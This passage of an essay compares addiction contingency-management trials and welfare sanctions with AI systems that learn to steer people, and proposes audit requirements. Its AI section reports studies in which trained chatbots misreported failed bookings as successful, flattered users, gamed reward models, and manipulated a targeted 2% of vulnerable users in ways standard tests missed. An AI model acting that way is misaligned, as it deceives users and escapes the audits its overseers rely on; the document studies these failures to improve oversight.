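The study was also observational. Researchers matched the veterans on many recorded characteristics but did not assign treatment at random. Recovery Research Institute's *Who receives contingency management for stimulant use disorder?* notes that most veterans with stimulant addiction still do not get it. Patients have to reach a clinic that offers it and be willing to return several times a week, and people who can manage that may be less likely to die even without the treatment. Treated veterans were also in hospital more often, perhaps because they were sicker to begin with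 or because regular visits got them help sooner. The result is encouraging and consistent with the trials, but the true effect could be much smaller than 41%.

### Paying for attendance instead of abstinence

Clinics often prefer to reward attendance because it needs no urine tests and suits patients who want to cut down without stopping completely. Hodgins, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement*, randomly assigned patients at two clinics in Alberta to usual care alone or usual care plus virtual prize draws for attending treatment. Patients earned more draws as they attended consecutively, and the number reset after an absence.

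| Outcome over three months | With rewards (43 people) | Usual care (45 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time in treatment | 62 days | 30 days |
| Longest run of weeks attended | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Share of days without substance use, before treatment | 33% | 38% |
| Share of days without substance use, third month | 67% | 61% |

Patients with rewards attended 2.34 times as many sessions. Substance use fell in both groups, and the trial detected no difference between them.

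The trial could have missed an effect of rewarding attendance on substance use. Hodgins and colleagues had planned for 118 people per group, and only 46 of the 88 participants came to the final study visit. The pandemic prevented regular urine testing, so the researchers had to rely on patients' own reports of their use. It also forced them to drop a third group that would have earned rewards for verified abstinence. The effect on attendance was still clear, even though the average patient earned only $59.

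A larger body of evidence also suggests that people mostly change the behaviour that earns the reward, with some benefit to related behaviour. *Contingency Management for Treatment Attendance* (Pfund, Ginley and colleagues, 2021) pooled ten studies with 1,841 participants. Rewards for attendance raised attendance by d = 0.47 and abstinence by only d = 0.22. The latter effect was smaller than earlier reviews had found for rewards tied to abstinence.

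In those ten studies, programmes that rewarded both attendance and abstinence did no better on either outcome than programmes that rewarded attendance alone, though the comparison is weak with so few studies.

Broad targets may also be harder to meet. In Bolívar and colleagues' review, rewards had an effect of d = 0.70 when patients had to avoid stimulants, but only d = 0.46 when they had to avoid two or more kinds of drug at once. A patient who has stopped using cocaine but still takes heroin may earn nothing under the broader rule.

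### The British heroin trial

A large English trial seems at first to contradict the idea that people change the behaviour that is rewarded. In *Using a pragmatically adapted, low-cost contingency management intervention to promote heroin abstinence*, Metrebian, Weaver and colleagues (2021) studied 552 people starting methadone or buprenorphine. They randomly assigned whole clinics, so that patients in the same waiting room would get the same offer. Some clinics gave a £10 supermarket voucher each week for arriving on time, others gave it for a clean urine test, and the rest gave no vouchers.

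In weeks 9 to 12, patients rewarded for attendance had 2.1 times the odds of a heroin-free test compared with patients in usual care (1.1 to 3.9). Patients rewarded for abstinence had 1.6 times the odds (0.9 to 3.0), which was not a statistically significant difference from usual care. The difference between the two kinds of reward was also well within the range of chance, so these results don't show that rewarding attendance works better.

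The abstinence programme was a weakened version of the treatment. Staff tested patients once a week, using a test that could detect heroin only from the previous one to three days. A patient could therefore use heroin for several days, stop before the appointment and still earn the voucher. The reward never grew, because staff at British clinics had found schedules of rising rewards too difficult to run. Recordings of the sessions also showed that staff followed the treatment manual only moderately well.

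The attendance result has a different weakness. Metrebian and colleagues counted a missed or refused research test as positive, which is normally a sensible precaution but can make better attendance look like less heroin use. Suppose half of 100 patients are off heroin, and they are as likely as the rest to provide a sample. If 90 patients provide one, 45 will count as heroin-free, but if only 70 do, 35 will. The researchers reduced this risk by collecting samples outside normal appointments and paying for travel, but they still missed more samples in the usual-care group than in the others.

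Patients' own reports showed no difference in heroin use between the groups at 12 weeks. These reports are not enough to tell whether use differed, because 33% of patients in usual care did not report their use, compared with 18% of those with attendance rewards. The patients who did not report may well have included people who had gone back to regular heroin use.

Patients responded to the rules, according to the attendance records. During the first four weeks, clinics in the abstinence group gave the voucher for a urine sample whatever the result. From week 5 they required a clean sample, and attendance fell from 53% to 45%. Some patients probably stayed away because they expected to fail. By week 12, attendance was 51% with attendance rewards, 33% with abstinence rewards and 24% with usual care.

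The gains also faded in this trial. An estimated 62% of patients rewarded for attendance had a heroin-free test in week 12, compared with 48% in usual care. By week 24 the figures had fallen to 45% and 37%, and the difference was no longer significant. Weekly appointments had ended along with the vouchers, so either change could explain the decline.

### Objections to paying patients

Some clinicians regard the rewards as coercive or manipulative. A patient who turns down the offer keeps the usual treatment and loses no money, which is an important protection. But $128 a week is hard for someone with almost no income to refuse, and a patient might agree to frequent urine tests mainly for the money. A clinic can limit the pressure through its choice of reward. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services advises clinics never to use time with one's children or faster access to treatment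 as a reward, because patients should have these whatever their test results. It also suggests that staff go through the rules with patients and let them help choose which behaviour to reward.

Another worry is that payment replaces a patient's own wish to recover. Psychologists have found this effect in experiments that rewarded people for activities they already enjoyed, such as puzzles, but giving up methamphetamine is not much like those activities. *Contingency Management Saves Lives* (Coughlin and Lin, 2025) cites studies in which patients who received rewards were at least as motivated as others. Coughlin and Lin advocate the treatment and led the veterans' study, but the follow-up data support them on this point. If rewards badly damaged motivation, treated patients should do worse than others once the money stops. On average, they do slightly better or about the same.

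Much of the treatment's design is there to prevent cheating. The South African clinic supervised patients while they gave urine samples and used temperature strips to check that the samples were fresh. Its tests detected methamphetamine used in the previous two to three days, and patients came three times a week, so few days went unchecked. The clinic gave no voucher for an unexplained absence and reset the patient's voucher schedule. These checks are intrusive, and they work only for behaviour that leaves a reliable trace.

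Patients might also spend the rewards on drugs. American officials recommend restricted vouchers over cash, although a supermarket voucher frees up money that a patient would have spent on food. The drug tests are a stronger safeguard, because a patient who uses the drug is likely to fail the next test and lose the next reward. In one study, patients paid in cash did not use more drugs than those given other rewards.

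*Gambling treatment service providers' views about contingency management* (Dorey, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a survey of 383 American treatment providers. Their most common objections were that the treatment was unaffordable (up to 74%, depending on the size of the reward) and that it would not address the underlying causes of addiction (52%). Dorey and colleagues also interviewed 30 British practitioners who treat gambling problems. Some feared that clients would manipulate the system and that checking their bank statements would damage trust, and some thought the rewards were too similar to gambling. Prize draws may be unsuitable for people with a gambling problem, and the Alberta trial excluded them for that reason.

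The most serious objection, on the evidence so far, is that the effects fade. Coughlin and Lin reply that even a temporary reduction in drug use can save a life, which is plausible when each use carries a risk of overdose. This defence is weaker when the aim is a lasting habit. Two or three clinic visits a week for months are also hard to combine with a job or a long bus journey, and trials rarely put a monetary value on this burden to patients.

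### Rewards and benefit sanctions compared

Contingency management and benefit sanctions are both attempts to change behaviour with money, but they differ in at least five ways. The Australian figures below come from the Targeted Compliance Framework.

| | Contingency management | Benefit sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Patients choose to join and keep usual care if they refuse | People who refuse the conditions can lose the benefit |
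| Size of loss | Rewards the patient has not yet earned | Income for rent and food, up to seven weeks' worth in Australia |
| Speed | Usually minutes after the test | About five business days for most Australian suspensions, often months for financial penalties |
| Accuracy of the test | A chemical test on a sample, sometimes supervised | A provider's report; officers rejected 27% of those they checked in the Penalty Zone |
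| Effect of an error | No voucher that day and smaller ones for a while | Late rent, debt or loss of the benefit |

The size of the loss may matter most to the person. In the classic schedule, one lapse costs at most about $440 in future vouchers. The patient still finishes with more money than someone who never joined, whereas a sanctioned person finishes with less than the benefit is supposed to guarantee. But a patient who has come to rely on vouchers for groceries will also feel a reset as a real loss.

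A patient with a false positive can give another sample two days later and start earning again. But someone who loses a phone or a home after a wrongful suspension may find it harder to attend the next appointment, which can lead to another penalty.

Sanctions have one financial advantage over rewards, which helps explain why governments use them. Suppose 80 of 100 claimants would attend an appointment anyway, and a $10 reward persuades another 10. The agency pays $900 for 10 extra attendances, or $90 each, because $800 goes to people who would have attended without the reward. If the threat of a sanction had the same effect, the agency would pay no rewards, but the 10 who still missed the appointment could lose income. Addiction clinics waste less of their reward money if few of their patients would stay abstinent without it.

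No trial shows which of these differences matters. The reward trials mostly compare rewards with usual care or another therapy, while the studies of sanctions estimate what happens to people who lose money or are threatened with losing it. None of them keeps the amount, speed and accuracy the same and changes only whether people gain or lose money. Contingency management's better record could come from any of its features or from a combination of them.

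The people and the behaviour differ as well. Patients in the reward trials had sought treatment and agreed to take part, and the British trial excluded people in treatment under a court sentence. Benefit conditions apply to everyone on the programme, including people who would never volunteer. Staying off a drug for two days is very hard but at least partly within a patient's control, whereas getting a job also depends on an employer. The attendance results are the most likely to apply to benefit conditions, since turning up for an appointment is much the same task in a clinic and an employment office.

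An employment agency could test this by randomly assigning willing claimants either to earn a small reward for each appointment they attend or to lose the same amount for each one they miss. Both groups would have the same notice, attendance checks and delay. The agency would have to follow everyone who left the benefit, and keep the deductions small enough that nobody could lose their home because of a mistaken one.

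## What carries over to AI that learns to influence people

A trial like that needs officials who want to know the answer, and in several of the welfare failures they did not. Australian officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, and Michigan's agency did not follow its own lawyer's advice. In the Netherlands, the law allowed ruinous repayments. One could reasonably conclude that bad law, cost-cutting and ignored warnings caused the harm, and that software was only the means. If so, these cases may offer little guidance about AI.

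One way to test this objection is to imagine that each agency had used more accurate software and changed nothing else.

### What a more accurate model would have changed

| Failure | Likely result with more accurate software |
|---|---|
| HMRC stopped Child Benefit for families who had never left | Mostly prevented, since payroll records would have cleared many of them |
| Rotterdam investigated people who had broken no rule | Partly prevented |
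| Arkansas miscoded cerebral palsy and cut people's care | Prevented |
| Robodebt inferred fortnightly income from annual pay | No change without fortnightly records |
| South Africa's tribunal could not consider new evidence | No change |
| Australia's outdated software cancelled payments that officers could have spared | No change, because the software left no room for their discretion |
| Dutch parents owed a year's benefit over a small gap | Worse |
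| Australian jobseekers earned demerits for tasks they could not do | Worse, because fewer missed tasks would have escaped notice |

The Dutch case shows how a more accurate model can do more harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 families have each received €10,000 and paid €300 too little towards their own contribution, and the rule reclaims the full €10,000 from each one found. A weak model that finds 30 of them leads to demands for €300,000, while a proportionate rule would reclaim €9,000. A model that finds 90 of them and flags no family wrongly leads to demands for €900,000 instead of €27,000.

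The objection is therefore right about much of the harm, and better prediction would not have spared most of these people. But it is less reassuring about AI than it first appears, because a capable system with a bad goal belongs in the "worse" rows of the table. A system that learns can also develop a harmful practice that nobody wrote down or wanted, whereas officials wrote Robodebt's averaging rule and the Dutch repayment rule, so a lawyer could read them and object.

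### How a steering system learns

Consider a hypothetical app that coaches jobseekers. Each morning it looks at what it knows about a person, such as the date of their last application, and picks one of several messages. It then records whether the person logs an application that day. For each kind of message and person, it keeps an estimate of how often the message works, and updates it after every attempt:

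new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the person logs an application and 0 if not. If a stern warning has an estimate of 0.30, one success raises it to 0.37 and one failure lowers it to 0.27. The app usually sends the message with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another in case it now works better.

After thousands of rounds, the app will favour whichever message produces the most logged applications. The estimate is the same whether the warning got someone to apply for a job or frightened them into logging an application they never made.

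Companies train chatbots in a broadly similar way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives a model a prompt, rates its responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The result of this process, called reinforcement learning, depends heavily on which signals the company chooses and how it weights them.

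### Why the score can rise without any help to the person

Most such methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They write θ for a person's current state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ(a) for the score that someone in that state would give to the system's action a. (The full version also tracks the state of the outside world.) A system that collects scores as it goes along, as a recommendation feed collects clicks, maximizes the total over H steps:

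U = R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + … + R_θ₍H−1₎(a₍H−1₎)

Each action adds a score to this total and can also change the θ used to score later actions. A system can therefore raise U by helping the person, that is, by doing things they already value. It can also raise U by changing the person's preferences so that its actions score better, or by making the person falsely believe that things went well.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially dislikes the theories and rates the first one −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. In the table, leaving Bob alone is assumed to score zero.

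| Conspiracy posts shown | Total by Bob's preferences at the time | Total by his original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead does best by converting Bob. In general, if changing someone lowers the score by C points once and then adds g points at every later step, the change raises the total score when more than C/g later steps remain. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a simple case with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be reversed. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than any the system could achieve without it, every optimal system with a long enough planning horizon will influence the person.

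Giving the system a short planning horizon does not solve the problem. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Scoring everything by the person's original preferences would protect Bob if he started out as a sceptic, but if he started out as a believer, the system would have an incentive to keep him one. We can't decide which preferences should count from the scores alone, because a patient who hates giving up methamphetamine at first and is later glad of it could have exactly the same scores as Bob, and most people would call that treatment successful. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action.

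### Models that learned whom to manipulate

The theory shows that an incentive to manipulate exists, but a real training method might never find the manipulative strategy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would find it, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained Llama on the ratings and repeated the process.

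Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book trips with a tool that returned an error users could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error, and it began to report failed bookings as successful. In a therapy setting, where simulated users wanted approval for drug use, violence or theft, it began to encourage them.

Realistically, not every user would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded them. The model learned to recognize these users from cues in their background. It encouraged harmful behaviour mostly with them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

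Rotterdam had so few records of people under 27 that errors about that group were hard to measure, and targeted manipulation creates a similar problem for auditors. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of theirs (0.98⁵⁰). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the manipulation either, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as it had before training.

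The attempted repairs were unreliable. Adding conventional safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false confirmations in the booking setting, but the trained model started to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

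These experiments used only simulated users and models that were small even for 2024. In the 2% experiment, the researchers also wrote background descriptions implying that the vulnerable users were gullible, although the targeting also appeared without such explicit hints. The results show that a common kind of training can produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

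### When users liked the wrong model

Evidence from a real product came the next year. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

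The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The results of automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results.

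OpenAI's managers, like Robodebt's, were at fault for trusting favourable figures over the doubts of people close to the work. But nobody at OpenAI had asked for a model that flattered users, and the mistake was failing to notice that training had produced one. The company also reversed course within days and published an explanation within about a week, whereas Robodebt ran for four years. It probably helped that the flattery was obvious to many users at once. The targeted kind that Williams and colleagues produced would have been much harder to spot.

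A company can also train a chatbot openly to hold people's attention. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nobody can compute engagement directly from a response, so the team trained reward models to predict which responses people would find engaging, then trained the chatbot to give responses that those models scored highly. The team tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure.

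The twelfth version was the exception. The reward model for user conversations rated its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. Yet engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to score well on the reward model in ways that did not please people, an example of Goodhart's law. Meta now treats any rate above 65% as a warning.

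Engagement per active user can also rise because less keen users quit, just as an employment agency's compliance rate can rise when people leave the benefit. Meta guards against this by also measuring how many people use the chatbot each day. But both figures are proxies, and neither distinguishes users who are enjoying the conversation from those who would rather stop.

### What a thumbs-up measures

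*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

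In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average. Where there were signs of actual harm, users who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for example after sending an ex-partner a message Claude had drafted, gave much lower ratings than average. Users who had come to believe something false still gave higher-than-average ratings.

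Later ratings would therefore catch some harms that immediate ratings miss, but not all of them. Someone who regrets a message knows that something went wrong, but someone with a new false belief is in Bob's position and judges the system using beliefs it has changed. The data are observational, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so they do not prove that people liked the harmful parts. Anthropic's own reward model also scored harmful responses less favourably than the raw ratings suggest. On 360 prompts written to provoke such responses, choosing the ones it scored highest did not greatly change how common harmful responses were.

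Experiments give firmer evidence about cause. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that affirmed what they had done or with one that did not. People who used the affirming version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a chatbot on these ratings would move it towards the affirming version, which made people less willing to repair their relationships.

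### How far conversation can change what people do

A steering system is dangerous only if its messages change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models talk with British adults for about seven minutes about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the larger of two experiments, these conversations made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign with their name and email address than people who chatted about something neutral.

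The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Packing the conversation with facts was among the best of eight strategies at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a real link between the two outcomes. Even so, a developer who tests only whether a model changes opinions may misjudge its effect on behaviour. Participants were paid, and signing a petition takes little effort, so the effect on harder decisions could be much smaller.

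AI models also outperformed skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and had three weeks' notice. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. In another test, the models raised over three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers. The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. When the researchers limited a model to short messages at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

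Optimizing AI for persuasion can make it less truthful. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate, as one would expect when models are scored only on whether they change people's minds.

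### Contingency management by app

Some software already pays people to change their behaviour, with their consent and for their benefit. *Digital Contingency Management for Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (Zhang and Hardcastle, 2025) tested an app that pays patients around Cincinnati for attending appointments and for drug-free urine tests. The app uses the phone's location to confirm attendance and puts the reward on a debit card that blocks bars, liquor stores and cash withdrawals. Patients could earn about $600 over a year, half of it in the first three months.

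| Average per patient over 12 months | With the app (66 people) | Usual treatment (59 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments attended | 69% | 50% |
| Urine tests passed | 92% | 85% |

Attendance improved more than abstinence, though abstinence had less room to rise. The comparison probably overstates the app's benefit. Staff offered the app to every other patient rather than assigning patients at random, and put those not offered it in the comparison group. Before statistical matching, the app group had 74 members and the comparison group 119, so if staff alternated consistently, about 45 people who were offered the app did not enrol. Those who did enrol may have been more motivated. The researchers matched the groups on gender, race, relationship status and insurance, none of which measures motivation.

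The app paid fixed amounts and learned nothing about individual patients. Zhang and Hardcastle suggest that machine learning could adjust the rewards. Traxler, Franck and Koffarnus (2026) took a first step towards this in *Toward a Predictive Model of Success in Contingency Management*, using data from 38 people who had been rewarded for not drinking in earlier studies. They aimed to predict who would succeed and, eventually, how large a reward each person needs. Their best model used age, anxiety and how steeply the person discounted delayed alcohol. Given one person who succeeded and one who did not, the model would score the first higher about 91% of the time.

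That figure is very likely too optimistic. Only ten of the 38 people failed, and the researchers chose the model from 32,767 possible combinations of 15 measurements. They calculated about a 4% chance that the combination they chose was the right one, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

Even an accurate version of the model would only predict which patients are likely to succeed with rewards, but a clinic needs to know how much the rewards would help each patient. Suppose one patient has a 75% chance of success without rewards and 80% with them, while another has a 10% chance without them and 40% with them. The model would rank the first patient higher, but rewards would raise the second patient's chance by six times as much. To measure that difference, researchers need data on similar patients who received no rewards, but Traxler and colleagues left the control groups out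 of their analysis.

A clinic could use such predictions to make its results look good by favouring patients who would have recovered anyway. If the clinic scored an adaptive system on clean tests per dollar, the system might learn to offer the smallest rewards to the people who would work hardest for a few dollars, who are probably the poorest. Both could happen even if the predictions were accurate.

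### Whether users can leave

The comparison with welfare is weakest on compulsion. A person who dislikes a chatbot can usually close it and keep their income, whereas an Australian jobseeker who ignored the Targeted Compliance Framework could lose the money they needed for rent. The measured harms are also much milder. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to different chatbots, or to none, for three weeks. People who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used a neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people.

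However, being able to leave protects people only if they notice a problem and want to go. Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the chatbot they would like to keep talking to, many because they felt it understood them best. Research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. Telling them may not be enough, since *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw the chatbot but did not stop it from influencing them.

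Subtle harm is also harder to contest. A person who receives a false debt notice can dispute the amount, but people aren't notified when a chatbot has made them more stubborn, so researchers have to look for the effect by comparing groups. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a set of nine experiments with 10,101 people, separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs or behaviour change. Developers need both measures because a manipulative tactic can fail and an honest-looking message can mislead.

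If a government built a steering system into a benefit, claimants would face both problems. They could not leave without losing money, and they might not know that the system was choosing its messages to influence them.

### Tailoring, constant change and scale

The welfare systems treated people with the same records alike, but an AI that learns to influence people can treat each person differently. Evidence is mixed on whether this makes its messages more persuasive. According to the summary in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), some studies found that tailored messages beat generic ones, while other large studies found little benefit over a strong generic message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals tailored using false information about the reader did worse than generic ones.

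Most of this research concerns messages tailored to facts about a person, such as age or personality. A system that tries different approaches on the same person for months could learn much more, including which ones work when that person is tired or lonely. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that such a system could gradually shift people's preferences in commercially or politically useful directions while appearing to serve them. This warning remains mostly untested because few experiments in this field last as long as three weeks.

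Scale is easier to establish. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025, with a single default personality. A fault that affected one in a thousand would reach 500,000 people, more than the 433,000 who received unlawful Robodebt claims over four years. The harm to each person would usually be far smaller, but one update can harm them all within a day or two.

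Frequent updates also make faults harder to investigate. Australia's software applied the old law to cancellations for more than two years, so the Ombudsman could trace a fault that stayed the same. Meta released eight versions of its social chatbot between August 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks. An auditor who spent two months examining one version would probably finish after Meta had replaced it.

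## Requirements for AI systems that steer people

Developers of a steering system need to plan its tests before launch, because they may replace a version while an auditor is still examining it. The welfare failures and the reward trials suggest nine requirements. Each has a drawback, and the evidence for them ranges from randomized trials to argument alone.

### The target and the price of errors

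A steering system should have to improve an outcome that someone measures independently of it. Robodebt's managers counted recorded savings and OpenAI counted thumbs-up ratings, and both figures looked good while the systems were misleading or harming people. An employment service could use earnings in payroll records six months later. The agency would name this outcome and the smallest worthwhile gain before launch, and the system would fail if earnings rose by less than that, even if task completion rose. The evidence for this requirement comes mainly from repeated cases, with some from trials, such as the small one in Alberta where rewards more than doubled attendance with no detectable effect on substance use. The main drawback is delay, and payroll records also miss cash work and unpaid care.

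The agency should also publish the loss it assigns to each kind of error, including the loss to the person affected. Outsiders can then use the threshold formula to check the system's settings. Suppose an agency assigns a loss of £1,000 to a wrongful suspension and £700 to a missed case. It should suspend someone only if it is more than 59% sure that suspension is deserved. If an audit finds that only 40% of the cases just above the system's threshold deserved suspension, the threshold is too low by the agency's own figures and the system fails the check.

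None of the agencies in these cases published such figures, so this requirement is supported only by argument, and nobody knows whether it would lead to fairer decisions. People will also disagree about what value to give a missed rent payment, but publishing the number lets them debate it.

### A hearing before the money stops

An agency should not stop income that a person needs for food or rent until someone has heard that person's side. Agencies in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia repeatedly stopped payments first and later cleared many of the people affected.

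A hearing is of little use if the person does not know what they are answering. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that Services Australia's template cancellation letter gave only one reason, that the person had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement. The letter put the right to a review in small print at the end. In one of the four recorded interviews the Ombudsman watched, the officer imposed a penalty without offering a review.

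An auditor can test this requirement by checking every suspension from the past three months for a conversation or written reply dated before the money stopped. If the agency could not reach the person, its records must show a fixed number of attempts by phone, post and text. If even one suspension has neither record, the agency has not met the requirement.

Hearings take staff time. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) says payment suspensions affect nearly 240,000 people every three months. If each person had a 20-minute hearing and an officer could spend 400 hours a quarter on hearings, Australia would need about 200 officers.

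### Audits, comparison groups and people who leave

Random audits should cover people the system passed over as well as those it flagged. An agency fails this requirement if it cannot state the error rate in each group, with a margin of error. DEWR would have fallen far short. It told the Ombudsman that it could not reliably tell from its records how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged between July 2022 and July 2024, or how complaints about providers had ended.

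Several cases support random audits, but small groups need extra attention. If a system manipulates only 2% of its users, an auditor has to read about 150 random conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one with an affected user. Sampling more heavily from people who seem vulnerable reduces the reading, but the auditor first has to guess who they are.

An audit can find wrong decisions, but it cannot show whether the system changes behaviour. For that, the agency has to assign some people at random to the ordinary service. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in employment from 30% to 33%, it would need about 3,800 people in each group. A small agency would have to run the trial with others or settle for detecting only large effects. The case for random assignment rests on a general but strong argument about cause and effect, which all the randomized trials of rewards also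 depended on. Nobody knows whether the service helps until the trial ends, though some people may object to withholding a service they believe is helpful from the comparison group.

When an agency measures results, it must count everyone who started with the system, including those who left. Of the nine requirements, this one has the best support from controlled studies, since monitoring in Belgium moved people onto disability insurance without getting more of them into work. Suppose an agency knows that 30% of its starting group have jobs but has lost track of another 10%. The true share could be anywhere from 30% to 40%, a range wide enough to hide most realistic effects. Limiting the untraced share to 3% would be strict but possible where agencies can match records. This tracking reduces privacy, because the agency keeps following people who no longer want anything from it. Asking the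 tax office for group totals instead of individual records would be less intrusive.

### Rewards, consent and a way out

Before a system threatens a penalty, the agency should test whether a reward for the same behaviour works. An agency that introduces a penalty without the results of such a trial does not meet this requirement. Randomized trials show that rewards can change behaviour, at least while the rewards last, but the argument for trying them first is that mistakes do less harm with rewards than with penalties.

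The Ombudsman counts 652,300 job seekers in Australia, so paying each of them a reward of A$10 a week could cost up to A$340 million a year. A 12-week trial that paid 2,000 of them would cost at most A$240,000. The agency should fix and publish the amounts, because a system that sets them individually may learn to pay the poorest people least.

People should also be able to refuse the system, or leave it later, without losing their income or access to a comparable service. To check this, a tester can pose as a claimant and ask to switch to a human adviser. If switching means three hours on hold or a much longer wait for appointments, people don't have a real choice to leave. This requirement rests on argument rather than trial evidence, because the reward trials enrolled volunteers and so could not show what difference consent makes. The agency also has to pay for enough advisers to serve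 the people who leave. Experiments with flattering chatbots suggest that the requirement gives little protection to people who enjoy being misled.

### When the law or the software changes

The agency should rerun its tests whenever the law changes or the developer updates the model. The evidence comes mostly from Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which kept cancelling payments automatically after Parliament had let officers decide whether to cancel them. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, neither agency's quality checks found the fault. DEWR already had reason to be careful, because in April 2020 its IT staff had found another error, which kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone too long.

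Lawyers should write the test cases from the new law, without looking at how the software works. In 2022, the government's own example of someone who attends later on the day of a missed appointment would have been enough to reveal the error. A tester who recorded this as a third failure without a reasonable excuse would have seen the software cancel the payment at once. Such tests delay each release a little, and a developer who updates a model every few weeks will have to automate them.

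In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) now tells agencies to consult the Attorney-General's Department before they request a law that lets software exercise discretion. The law must also name a position whose holder is ultimately responsible. This guidance would probably not have prevented the 2022 fault, because nobody had asked to automate the new discretion.

The agency should decide before launch what result will make it stop. For example, it could pause all suspensions if more than 10 of 200 suspensions chosen at random in a month prove wrong. A system with a true error rate of 27%, like that of the reports from Australia's Penalty Zone, would almost certainly exceed this limit in the first month. A system with an error rate of 3% would have about a 4% chance of exceeding it in any month, and a nearly 40% chance of doing so at least once in a year. Needless pauses are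 a real drawback, but Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS suggest the limit is worth having, since both ran for years after staff or lawyers had raised concerns.

After stopping, the agency should find and repay everyone the fault affected without waiting for them to apply. DEWR's first letters to people whose payments it had unlawfully cancelled did not give the date of the cancellation or the reasons for it. By December 2025 it had not recommended compensation for 313 of these people. Paying them the same average amount as the others would have cost about A$450,000, though some may have had no claim.

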